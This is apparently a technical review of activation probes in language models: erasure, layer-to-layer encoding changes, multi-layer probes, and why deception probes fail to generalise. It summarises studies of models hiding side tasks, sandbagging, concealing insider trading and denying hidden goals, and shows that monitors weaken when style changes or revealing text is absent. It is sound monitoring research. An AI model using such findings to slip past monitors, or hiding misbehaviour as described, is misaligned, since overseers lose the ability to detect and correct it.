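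| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| MLP | 93% | 60% | 33 points |

The MLP gains three points on the real labels and ten on the meaningless ones. Better memorisation could account for its whole advantage, so the three points are not good evidence that the model stores part of the concept nonlinearly. Turkish was an exception in Li and Subramani's results. For several model families, the MLP was more selective than the linear probe on Turkish, especially for base forms, which suggests it found regularities the linear probe could not use.

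Li and Subramani also interpret a negative difference as a sign that the MLP's extra capacity captures spurious correlations, but that does not necessarily follow. A high score on random labels shows that the MLP can memorise, not that it relied on memorisation for the real labels. The linear probes for inflection were also already more than 90% accurate in most cases, so an MLP had little room to improve on the real labels but plenty on the random ones. Its selectivity could therefore fall even if all of its improvement on the real labels came from genuine nonlinear structure.

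Control tasks are harder to design for a concept such as deception, because the same text seldom appears in both training and test data. The random labels have to be assigned to something that does recur, such as a topic, an author or a prompt template. If a probe can learn arbitrary labels for templates, its success at detecting deception may come from recognising which templates produced the deceptive examples.

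How much this matters depends on the probe's purpose. Someone studying how a model represents deception needs to know which part of the computation the model did. Someone building a monitor can accept a probe that does some of the computation itself, as long as it works on new inputs. Memorisation is a problem for both, because a monitor that has learned particular words or templates will fail when they change.

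### Erasing a nonlinear encoding

Erasing a concept so that one kind of nonlinear probe can't read it may still leave it readable by other kinds, so a researcher's choice of probe can matter. In 2022, Ravfogel and a different group of colleagues tested erasure with kernel methods, which apply a linear procedure to a large set of nonlinear functions of the activation, such as all products of its coordinates. Their erasure method could stop a probe that used the same functions from reading a concept, but it did not reliably stop other kinds of nonlinear probe.

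A single coordinate is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose the positive examples have h = −1 or h = 1 equally often. Three-quarters of the negative examples have h = 0, and the rest are divided equally between −2 and 2. Both classes have an average h of 0 and an average h² of 1. By the equal-means theorem in *LEACE*, applied to h and h² as if they were two coordinates, no quadratic probe can achieve a lower logistic loss than a constant guess. Yet the fourth-degree polynomial

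(h² − ½)(2 − h²)

equals ½ for every positive example and −1 or −7 for every negative one, so it separates the classes perfectly.

Blocking all quadratic probes in this sense requires both classes to have the same average for every coordinate and every product of two coordinates. In 4,096 dimensions, that means matching about 8.4 million averages. Each higher degree adds more, so erasure aimed at one nonlinear family doesn't generally guarantee protection against another. Blocking every possible probe requires the two classes to have identical distributions, which means removing all information about the concept. *LEACE*, published a year after the kernel experiments, gave an exact solution for linear probes only.

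### What a nonlinear probe costs

A linear probe with 4,096 coordinates can fit arbitrary labels on about 4,000 examples. A full quadratic probe can fit them on more than 8 million, far more than most labelled datasets contain, so its training accuracy is almost meaningless. Smaller nonlinear probes may also need a lot of data. Oldfield and colleagues trained on nearly 70,000 prompts. They did not test small datasets, but they expect polynomials and MLPs to need stronger regularisation there. Many datasets of deceptive or otherwise dangerous behaviour have far fewer than 70,000 examples.

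Reducing the number of coordinates first makes it practical to fit a quadratic probe, but the usual method, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, can discard the concept. Lee and Kondor fitted a quadratic probe to the top 64 such directions in Pythia-410M. Its balanced accuracy for singular against plural was 85.5%, compared with 92.9% for a linear probe on all 1,024 coordinates. When related concepts are known, as they were for agreement, the scores of linear probes for those concepts are better inputs for the quadratic probe.

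A nonlinear probe is therefore most promising when there is a specific reason to expect the concept to depend on a product or a distance, such as when a monitor must detect a mismatch between a request and a response. Without such a reason, an easy first check is to train separate linear probes on subsets of the data, such as black's turns and white's turns in Othello-GPT. If a flexible probe still does better, its gain should also hold against a trained linear baseline, across several training runs, and on test data from a different source. The polynomial probe's gain on Qwen would have looked worthwhile if it had been tested only on the validation prompts.

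## How does an encoding change from layer to layer, and do probes at several layers help?

A probe that finds nothing at layer 10 of a transformer may succeed at layer 20, so researchers usually train a separate probe at each layer and keep the best one. This does not show whether the layers encode the concept in the same way, or whether a probe that reads several layers together would find more. Rotating the whole residual stream applies the same rotation at every layer, so any change in the encoding from one layer to the next must come from what the layers write to the stream.

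### How a direction turns when layers only add

Let m⁽ℓ⁾ be the mean difference between deceptive and honest examples after layer ℓ. The next layer adds a vector to every activation, so

m⁽ℓ⁺¹⁾ = m⁽ℓ⁾ + δ⁽ℓ⁺¹⁾

where δ⁽ℓ⁺¹⁾ is the average vector added to deceptive examples minus the average vector added to honest ones. The direction stays the same only if δ⁽ℓ⁺¹⁾ is zero or parallel to m⁽ℓ⁾.

Suppose the deceptive examples have a mean of (1, 0) and the honest ones a mean of (−1, 0), with independent noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. A probe with weights (1, 0) has an AUROC of 0.92. The next layer uses attention to retrieve from other token positions whether the text is deceptive. The table shows some of the additions the layer might then make. Those that depend on the concept have opposite signs for deceptive and honest texts.

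| What the layer adds | New mean difference | Cosine with the old one | AUROC of the old probe | AUROC of a fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| A copy of the concept, ±(0, 2) | (2, 4) | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| A move of the concept, ±(−1, 1) | (0, 2) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Unrelated information of variance 8 along (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

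The cosine between two layers' directions is an unreliable guide to whether a probe from one layer will work at the other. Writing a copy turns the mean difference by 63 degrees, but the old probe works as well as before because the first coordinate hasn't changed. Writing unrelated information over the first coordinate makes the old probe much worse without turning the mean difference.

To move a concept, a layer has to subtract what earlier layers wrote. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers in trained models partly cancel each other's contributions, but their result doesn't show whether this moves particular concepts.

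### How far directions turn

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured how a concept's direction turns across layers for 17 concepts, including deception, sentiment and plurality, in 29 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each concept had about 250 pairs of sentences, one expressing the concept and one not. At every layer, Henry took the difference between the two class means at the last token as the direction, and computed a separation score by dividing the distance between the means by the typical spread within a class. This score rises and falls with depth. Henry divided the layers into regions at the score's low points, which gave an average of 2.2 regions per concept and model, and compared the directions in each region's first and last layers.

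The average cosine was 0.285, and it was below 0.5 for 91.5% of the 493 concept-model pairs. At the layer where a concept's direction turned fastest, its cosine with the direction one layer earlier averaged 0.62. All these cosines are absolute values, so a complete reversal would count as no turn.

A cosine of 0.285 would weaken a probe without making it useless. Suppose the class means at the end of a region are four noise standard deviations apart and the noise is equal in all directions. A mean-difference probe trained there would have an AUROC of 0.998, and one trained at the start of the region would have 0.79 when applied at the end.

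Part of the apparent turning could be estimation error. Henry split the sentence pairs in half and computed the direction separately from each half. In seven models the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970, so the method is reliable at the layers tested. But those were the layers where the classes separate best, and estimates at the first layer of a region are noisier. If the noise in the two layers is independent, error alone would produce a cosine of 0.285 only if the two half-sample estimates at the first layer had a cosine of about 0.04. That is conceivable in a model's earliest layers, where the last token has received little information from the text, but Henry thinks noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The average also depends on where the regions begin and end, since the direction has fewer layers in which to turn when a region is narrow.

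Henry describes the direction as settling at the end of a region. Where another layer followed, the direction had an average cosine of 0.828 with the direction in the next layer, or an angle of about 34 degrees, so it was still turning, though more slowly. Henry did not measure whether the direction persists to the output.

A second experiment tested whether the layer just after a region is especially good for taking a concept's direction from. In 341 of 493 cases, removing the direction at that layer reduced the separation in the final layer more than removing it at the region's peak. But that layer is always at least as deep as the peak, and a later removal leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. When Henry compared it with other layers at similar depths, removal there had the larger effect only 263 times, which is no better than chance. Depth explained the advantage,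 so the experiment gives no reason to prefer that layer for a probe.

### Where a probe still works at another layer

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between layers directly. They had Gemma 3 27B choose which task to do from each of many pairs, and calculated from its choices how strongly it preferred each task. They then trained linear probes at 20 layers to predict these preferences from the activation at the end of the prompt. The correlation between predicted and measured preferences was already about 0.6 at layer 2, peaked at about 0.83 around layer 30, and declined slowly afterwards.

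The probes' weights fell into two groups, one from layers 2 to 17 and one from layers 29 to 59. Any two probes in the later group had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and neighbouring ones at least 0.8, but the early probes were nearly orthogonal to the late ones. Probes from each group also predicted preferences poorly from the other group's activations. Since both groups worked at their own layers, the preferences were readable in both ranges, but along different directions.

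The early and late probes may detect different things. A linear probe on a separate text-encoding model also predicted Gemma's preferences fairly well, so a task's topic helps a lot in predicting whether Gemma will choose it. The early probes could be detecting that topic, while the late ones detect something closer to Gemma's evaluation of the task. If we judged only by how well the probes predicted, both would count as encodings of preference.

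Gilg and colleagues tested predictions as well as weights, and they warn against taking a low cosine between weights as evidence of different features. In another experiment, they trained probes at layer 32 while Gemma played different personas, such as an evil or a lazy character. The probes' weights had an average cosine of only 0.09, but every probe predicted the other personas' preferences better than the similarity between the personas' preferences would explain.

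Two probes can have very different weights and nearly identical scores because weights barely matter along directions in which the activations barely vary. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second, and the two coordinates are independent. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) look almost opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.92, but their scores have a correlation of 0.995.

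Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found an encoding that changed abruptly rather than gradually. They trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions of Sudoku puzzles, then trained 243 linear probes on its activation at the token that marks the end of the puzzle's given numbers. Each probe tested whether a particular digit was already in a particular row, column or 3 × 3 box. Probes trained on layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, but those trained on layers 4 to 7 transferred almost perfectly across the middle layers.

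Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the model has no such representation in its early layers, forms it at layer 4 and then keeps it in the same directions. They also showed that the model uses this representation. When they changed an activation along three of these directions to indicate that a digit was already in a cell's row, column and box, the model's preferred next move changed in 99% of cases.

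A probe trained at layer 2 may fail at layer 5 because the concept's direction has changed or because the probe never found the concept at layer 2. The probe's accuracy at layer 2 helps distinguish these cases. Gemma's early-layer preference probes worked at the layers where Gilg and colleagues trained them, so their failure at later layers indicates that the direction changed. The Sudoku probes reached perfect accuracy only in the middle layers, which fits the explanation that the earlier probes had captured little that could transfer.

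### What another layer can add

Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer below. At token position t,

h_t⁽ℓ⁺¹⁾ = F(h₁⁽ℓ⁾, h₂⁽ℓ⁾, …, h_t⁽ℓ⁾)

where F is a function that stays fixed once training is over. Someone with all the activations at layer 10 and a copy of the model's weights could therefore calculate layer 11, then layer 12, and so on to the output. This limits what a probe can gain from reading more layers. Layers 10, 20 and 30 together contain no information about the input beyond what all the positions of layer 10 contain. The same holds for concepts about the model's own state, such as whether it believes what it is writing, because that state also follows from the input and the weights. Models usually pick their output words partly at random, but each word they pick becomes part of the input for the next one.

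The limit applies to all positions together, but most probes read only one. Suppose every text in a dataset ends with a full stop. The last token then starts with nearly the same vector in every text, so a probe there can learn almost nothing. By layer 20, attention may have moved information to that token about whether the text contains a threat. A probe on the last token can therefore gain information from a later layer, even though the earlier tokens already contained it. Similarly, even the lowest layer of the Sudoku model contains every given number somewhere, but the information has to reach the token that the probes read.

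Later layers can also lose information or make it harder to read. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, had models process questions followed by either a correct or an incorrect one-word answer, and trained linear probes to tell the two apart. In all six models with usable results, probe accuracy peaked between 21% and 52% of the way through the layers, then fell by 7 to 12 percentage points towards the last layer. Peak accuracy in the largest model was 85%. A monitor at the last layer would have missed cases that a monitor halfway up could catch.

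Joining two layers also lets a linear probe compute something new. If it gives weights w to layer 10 and v to layer 11, its score is

w·h⁽¹⁰⁾ + v·h⁽¹¹⁾ = (w + v)·h⁽¹⁰⁾ + v·Δ⁽¹¹⁾

where Δ⁽¹¹⁾ is what layer 11 added. The probe can weight this addition separately from what was there before, which a linear probe on layer 11 alone cannot do. Since Δ⁽¹¹⁾ depends nonlinearly on layer 10, the joined probe is in effect a nonlinear probe on layer 10. But here the model has carried out the nonlinear step, so a success is better evidence about the model than the success of an MLP probe that carries it out for itself.

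### Averaging, joining and attention

The simplest way to use several layers is to train one probe at each and average their scores. This helps when the probes make different mistakes. Suppose a concept z is 1 or −1, and the probe at each of six layers outputs z plus normally distributed noise of variance 9. Each probe has an AUROC of 0.68. If the noise is independent across layers, averaging divides its variance by six and raises the AUROC to 0.88. But the residual stream carries most of its contents forward, so a text that causes an error in the probe at layer 15 will often cause one at layer 16 too. With a correlation of 0.8 between the noise at any two layers, averaging raises the AUROC to only 0.70.

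Averaging can even lower the AUROC. Let n be a property unrelated to the concept, such as how formal a text is, with mean 0 and variance 9. One direction at layer A gives z + n, and another at layer B gives only n.

| Score | What it equals | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | z + n | 0.68 |
| Layer B | n | 0.50 |
| Average of the two | ½z + n | 0.59 |
| Layer A minus layer B | z | 1.00 |

For layer A, the score of a random positive example minus that of a random negative one has mean 2 and variance 18, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√18) = 0.68. Averaging halves the contribution of z and leaves n unchanged, which gives Φ(1/√18) = 0.59. Subtracting removes n.

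Anyone who tested the layers one at a time would discard layer B, because it contains nothing about z. But layer B is useful because it shows how much of layer A's score to ignore. Averaging separately trained probes wouldn't use this information either. A probe for z at layer B would end up with weights near zero, because n alone doesn't help predict z, so the average would rank examples much as layer A's probe does by itself.

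Joining the two layers' activations into one vector solves this problem, because a single probe trained on that vector can learn the weights 1 and −1. The joined probe can also compute any average of the layers' linear scores, so with enough data it will do at least as well as averaging. But it has more weights to fit. Six layers of 4,096 coordinates need 24,576 weights and a constant, enough to fit arbitrary labels on more than 24,000 examples. The subtraction also depends on n appearing in both layers in the same proportion as during training. If layer A contained z − n on some new kind of text, the difference would be z − 2n, with an AUROC of 0.59, and the probe for layer A alone would do better.

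Attention across layers lets the weight of each layer depend on the input. Suppose layer A holds z exactly for half of the texts and only noise of variance 9 for the rest, while layer B does the reverse. Reading z from either layer alone gives an AUROC of 0.69, their average gives 0.68, and no other fixed weighting does much better. If the activations indicate which layer holds z for a given text, an attention probe can learn to weight that layer alone and read z perfectly. In 2025, Malavika Suresh and colleagues used attention across the layers at a single token position to detect false statements by language models. As with an MLP, the drawback of this flexibility is that the probe can also learn accidental features of the training texts.

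### Four probes on the same six layers

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) compared these approaches on some of the largest openly available models. The goal was to detect knowing falsehoods, defined as statements that a model believes to be false. The training set, FIBS ("Falsehoods in Broad Settings"), has 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources. In nearly all of the false ones, the model contradicts something stated earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the label doesn't depend on which model the probe reads.

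All four probes read the same six layers, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth:

- The linear ensemble has one linear probe per layer, each reading a single token near the end of the text, and averages the results.
- The MLP ensemble works in the same way, but each layer has an MLP with 256 neurons.
- The EFC probe ("early-fusion covariance") joins the six activations at each token and reduces them to 64 numbers. It then classifies the text from the averages of these numbers over the tokens and from how they vary together.
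- The axial probe is a small transformer with four blocks. Each block attends first across tokens and then across layers.

The main test used SHADE-Arena, a set of environments in which a model works as an agent on ordinary tasks. In some runs, the model's instructions also included a hidden side task that the user hadn't asked for. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran each probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and used the difference between the two scores. The EFC and axial probes read all the tokens of the question and answer, while the two ensembles read one token. The positive examples were the steps from the first side-task action onwards.

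On Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the probes scored as follows:

| Probe | How it combines layers | Tokens it reads | Weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | averages scores | one | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| MLP ensemble | averages scores | one | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| EFC | joins activations | question and answer | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Axial | attention | question and answer | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

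The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order falls from 11% to 2% between the first row and the last. The linear ensemble already uses the same six layers as the other probes, so using several layers doesn't explain the drop. Replacing its linear probes with MLPs changes neither the layers nor the token, so the first 5 percentage points can be attributed to nonlinearity within each layer. The other 4 points could come from any of several differences between the MLP ensemble and the EFC and axial probes, which combine layers before scoring, read more tokens and use different nonlinear functions. The comparison can't separate these causes, because none of the four probes combines layers at a single token or reads many tokens at a single layer. The number of weights alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the EFC probe has half as many as the MLP ensemble.

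The gain also appeared only in Kimi K3. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested nine models, and on the other larger ones all four probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. One possible reason they considered is that Kimi K3 keeps its earlier reasoning in the text it processes, whereas the others remove it. But when they kept the reasoning for Nemotron 3, a family of models from Nvidia, the EFC and axial probes still did no better than the ensembles. It remains unclear why Kimi K3 differs.

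The EFC probe caught more side-task steps than any of the other three probes on both Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen 3.5 model, at a threshold where 1% of harmless steps raise a false alarm. On that Qwen model, it also caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of them than Kimi K3 did when reading the transcript as a monitor. Hollinsworth and colleagues set these thresholds on the test data, so the false-alarm rate could differ from 1% in real use.

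Other tests used falsehoods that nobody could identify from the text alone. In one, a model gave the same answer to an exam question ten times out of ten before a hint pushed it towards a different answer. The EFC and axial probes consistently beat both ensembles at detecting when the model gave an answer it didn't believe. In another, Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions, and all four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. More flexible ways of combining layers and tokens thus helped only on some tasks.

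Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a much simpler baseline, which compares the model's own probabilities for the two answers to the inserted question, and it often did about as well as the axial probe. As with "king" and "queen", the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is a weighted sum of the final hidden state's coordinates, so the baseline is a linear probe on the last layer whose weights are already part of the model. On the exam questions, both it and the axial probe scored nearly perfectly on the larger Qwen models. Across eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe. For the side tasks, however, the best trained probe on each model caught more cases than the baseline at a 1% false-alarm rate. A well-chosen question can evidently lead a model to encode a concept in a form that its own readout can use, which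 reduces the need for a complicated probe.

### A linear probe on every layer

Joining layers can help even when the probe remains linear. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to detect dangerous requests from the joined activations of all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In their comparison of design choices, using several layers substantially improved the probe.

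Because this probe is linear, the improvement can't come from an MLP or attention inside it. It could come from cancelling unrelated information (as in the example with z and n), averaging out errors, or including a layer that happened to be better than the one used in the single-layer probe. A developer deciding whether to use a joined probe would want to compare it with the best single-layer probe, with the layer chosen on held-out data.

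According to an earlier version of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, smoothing the scores over neighbouring tokens and using a loss function that weights some tokens more than others were also crucial to the linear probes' performance. A multi-layer probe trained without these two choices could have done badly for reasons unrelated to its layers.

When every detector was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the best linear probe was nearly as robust as separate language models trained as classifiers. The errors of the probe and a classifier were also closer to independent than those of two classifiers. Averaging detectors works best when their errors are independent, and combining the probe with a classifier caught more and used less compute than combining two classifiers. Probes on two neighbouring layers of one model are much less likely to make independent errors.

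For deception, the choice of layer may matter less than other decisions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 linear probes that differed in their system prompts, training data, layers and ways of combining tokens. The design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, far more than the layer did. That percentage depends on the range of options tested, so a study that included very early layers would probably attribute more of the variance to the layer. Even at a well-chosen layer, a deception probe can fail because its training examples led it to learn the wrong direction, and reading more layers doesn't correct that.

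## Why does a probe that worked fail on new inputs or after further training?

A probe can do well on held-out examples and still fail in use. Sometimes the model is unchanged, but the new inputs lack a regularity that the probe relied on, so the probe needs more varied training examples. In other cases, developers have trained the model further, and even familiar inputs now produce different activations. Adjusting the threshold or retraining the probe may then be enough.

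### A truth direction that flips under negation

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained why such a probe can fail on statements that contain "not". In their account, language models encode truth along two directions. One keeps its sign under negation, so true statements are always on the same side. The other flips, so true affirmative statements are on one side and true negated statements are on the opposite side. Leaving out a constant, we can write an activation as

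h = τg + τpq + noise

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g lies along the stable direction, and q lies along the one that flips. If g is (1, 0) and q is (0, 2), four statements have these average activations:

| Statement | True? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 2) |
| Paris is in Spain | no | (−1, −2) |
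| Paris is not in Spain | yes | (1, −2) |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 2) |

The second coordinate shows whether the claim would be true without the "not". For affirmative statements, this is the same as truth. A probe trained on them will therefore use both coordinates, and will give the second more weight because it separates the classes more widely. With independent noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, the results are as follows:

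| Training statements | Probe weights | AUROC on affirmative statements | AUROC on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, 2) | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| Negated | (1, −2) | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| Both | (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe trained on affirmative statements ranks nearly all negated ones backwards. A probe trained on both kinds works on both, but does slightly worse on affirmative statements than the first probe. A developer who tested only on affirmative statements would therefore choose the probe that fails on negated ones.

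Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether the same two-direction idea helps detect deception. They trained several kinds of probe on invented falsehoods and tested them on four other kinds of lie, at two depths of the model Mistral Small 3.1. A probe restricted to a plane for truth and polarity had an average AUROC of 0.48, and logistic regression had 0.47, so neither did better than guessing. The plane helped somewhat when the model was hiding a user's gender (0.61 against 0.56 at the deeper layer). These results are weak evidence against the original account, because the test sets differed in why the model lied and did not pair statements with their negations.

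Some of the probes' failures did resemble the one in the table. When models falsely denied knowing something hazardous, the logistic regression probe had an AUROC of only 0.13 to 0.14. Moustafa and colleagues interpret this as a reversal of the deception direction. A simpler possibility is that the probe had learned to detect invented detail, which a short denial lacks and an honest answer to a technical question may seem to contain.

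### From one kind of deception to another

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, measured transfer between three datasets on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In one dataset, a system prompt told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. Another contained role play in which a character had to deceive someone, and the third contained answers that contradicted the model's apparent beliefs. Kumar trained a linear probe on each dataset, using the activation at the last token of the answer and the layer that worked best for that dataset. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROCs were:

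| Trained on | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Each probe was almost perfect on its own dataset. Across datasets, only the role-play probe transferred, and only to factual questions. The other five AUROCs were about 0.5 or lower. The lowest, 0.147, means the probe ranked 85% of pairs in the wrong order. Reversing its sign would have raised the AUROC to 0.853, but nobody could have known to do this without labelled examples of the new kind.

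In Kumar's results, the six cross-dataset AUROCs average about 0.53 in the smallest model, 0.58 in the one with 12 billion parameters, and 0.42 in the largest. Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception become more separate as models grow, but the drop appears only in the largest model. With one model at each size and three datasets, it could be peculiar to that model.

Kumar tested whether the probes failed because the best layer for one dataset was a poor layer for another. He retrained each probe on its original dataset, but at the layer that was best for the dataset it would be tested on. The average AUROC fell by 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and by 0.028 in the largest. Kumar's averages for the original probes in this comparison, 0.711 and 0.602, do not match the transfer results, which average 0.58 and 0.42, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But neither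 set of figures is evidence that a better choice of layer would have made the probes transfer.

### Does this rule out a single direction?

Kumar also concludes that deception does not lie along a single direction, partly from an experiment with principal components. These are directions at right angles, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. On the factual questions, a probe using only the first component had an AUROC between 0.609 and 0.804, depending on the model. With five components it was at least 0.908, and with fifty it was at least 0.994.

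This experiment is consistent with a single direction for deception. A linear probe on five components computes a weighted sum of them, which is also a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so it reads one direction. The ordinary linear probe, which had an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model, also reads one direction. The experiment shows only that the successful direction differs from the direction of greatest variation. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to deception, while another is close to 1 for deceptive answers and −1 for honest ones. The first principal component will lie almost exactly along the unrelated coordinate and have an AUROC of about 0.5, although the other coordinate separates the classes perfectly.

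Kumar also tested whether many pairs of answers share a direction. The test took the difference between the deceptive and the honest activation in each pair, and compared the largest principal component of these differences with the largest component after randomly reversing some of them. No dataset passed, but a test of this form could hardly have detected a shared direction even if there was one. A reversed vector extends just as far along the same line, so reversing some differences doesn't change the principal components unless the analysis first subtracts the average difference. Subtracting the average, as is usual, removes the shared direction from the real data and largely leaves it in the randomly reversed data.

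The failure to transfer is stronger evidence. If deception had one direction and each probe had learned it, every probe would have worked on every dataset. So either there is no common direction or the probes didn't learn it. The second can happen, as in the negation example, where the probes trained on one kind of statement scored 0.03 on the other kind, although the direction (1, 0) worked for both.

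In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found signs of such a common part in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on reports that concealed insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Its AUROCs were 0.706 and 0.606. They then searched the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations for small sets that transferred well. Probes restricted to the best sets, which had about 15 components, reached 0.929 and 0.832, close to the 0.936 and 0.869 of probes trained directly on the new data.

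The search used labels from the new datasets to choose the components, so it shows what was possible in principle. But the weights came only from role play, so the role-play activations contained information that was useful on the new datasets, and the ordinary probe had relied on other information. In a version without labels from the new datasets, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the most extreme examples for each component and judge whether the contrast would carry over. The 19 components it rated highest gave an AUROC of 0.881 on insider trading, which recovered most of the possible improvement, and 0.662 on sandbagging, which recovered only a quarter. The experiments cover one model and one source of training data.

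### New styles and the choice of training data

A change of style can make a probe fail. Kumar took the probe trained on plain factual questions and added a style instruction to the model's system prompt, such as answering like a pirate or a small child. The probe for the largest model fell from an AUROC of 0.993 to between 0.429 and 0.544 in all eight styles. The average AUROC over the styles was highest in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.759, and lowest in the largest, at 0.485. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, and so overwrite the small differences in wording that the probe had learned.

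More varied training data seemed to solve the problem. Kumar trained new probes on plain answers and answers in four of the styles, then tested them on the other four. Their average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the largest model. This suggests that the activations contain a signal that persists across styles.

It would be wrong to credit the varied data with the whole rise from 0.485 to 0.983. Kumar chose a new layer for the largest model in the second experiment, layer 34 instead of 27. At the new layer, a probe trained only on plain answers already averaged 0.921 on the unseen styles:

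| Probe for the 27-billion-parameter model | Average AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|
| Layer 27, plain training data | 0.485 |
| Layer 34, plain training data | 0.921 |
| Layer 34, plain data and four other styles | 0.983 |

The varied data thus added 0.062, and most of the rise came before that data was added. The choice of layer may therefore matter a great deal for new styles, even though it made little difference between datasets. But the change of layer may not explain all of the earlier rise. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the average for a probe trained on plain answers also rose between the two experiments, from 0.778 to 0.916, and Kumar reports a change of layer only for the largest model.

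Adding more kinds of examples does not always help. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, separately and together. The mixture was not the best training set for any of their four tests, and at the shallower of the two layers it was the worst on average. All the training sets came from one collection of conversations, so even the mixed examples had much in common. Variety is most likely to help when it breaks the correlation that misleads the probe, as negated statements do in the truth example.

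### Does the probe read the behaviour or its setting?

A system prompt that tells a model to lie changes the activations whether or not the model succeeds in lying. Kumar found that 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers to factual questions still contained the correct answer. In both models tested, the probe distinguished these failed lies from honest answers as well as it distinguished successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. It must therefore have detected the instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than the falsehood. Better results on new styles may likewise show only that a probe has learned to recognise the prompt more reliably.

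A probe may also fail because it relies on text that reveals the behaviour, and new inputs may lack that text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined probes for sandbagging, flattery of the user's opinions, and bias. Removing the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The paper also tested probes on models trained to show sandbagging or bias without mentioning it. The AUROC for sandbagging was 0.51, compared with 0.89 when the text contained evidence, and the AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74.

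One reason to monitor activations is to detect what the text does not reveal, but these results show that a probe's good performance on revealing text is poor evidence of how it will perform without such text. The models may still have had an internal signal for the hidden behaviour, since training a probe on revealing text does little to make it learn a subtler signal.

Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text can reveal the problem early. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) makes this comparison for probes that detect harmful requests. The training set contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), alongside harmful ones with similar words. On types of questions absent from training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text classifier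 reached 0.728. On prompts from another benchmark, the probes' AUROCs were 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier's was 0.640, so the probe's advantage fell to 0.03 in one of the four models.

The probes also flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts in the second benchmark, so they had evidently learned, in part, what a harmful request sounds like. A score threshold that caught 90% of harmful prompts in the training set caught only 19 to 34% of those in the second benchmark.

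### One concept with many encodings, or several concepts?

When a deception probe fails on a new dataset, the model may have encoded the same concept differently there, or researchers may have labeled several different concepts "deception". The second explanation is plausible because the datasets cover different behaviors that occur for different reasons, such as obeying an instruction to give a false answer, speaking as a dishonest character, and denying dangerous knowledge.

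In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan and colleagues tested whether a probe does better when its training matches the kind of deception. Each probe learned to tell whether the model had received an honest or a deceptive system prompt while processing the same factual statement. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement, where the model could usually tell whether it was true. They wrote 23 pairs of prompts based on a classification of human behaviour that includes bluffing, concealment and white lies, with a few harmless behaviours as controls. They then tested the probes on ten datasets, using Gemma 2 9B:

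| Probe | Average AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard pair of prompts | 0.689 |
| Single pair with the best average on validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

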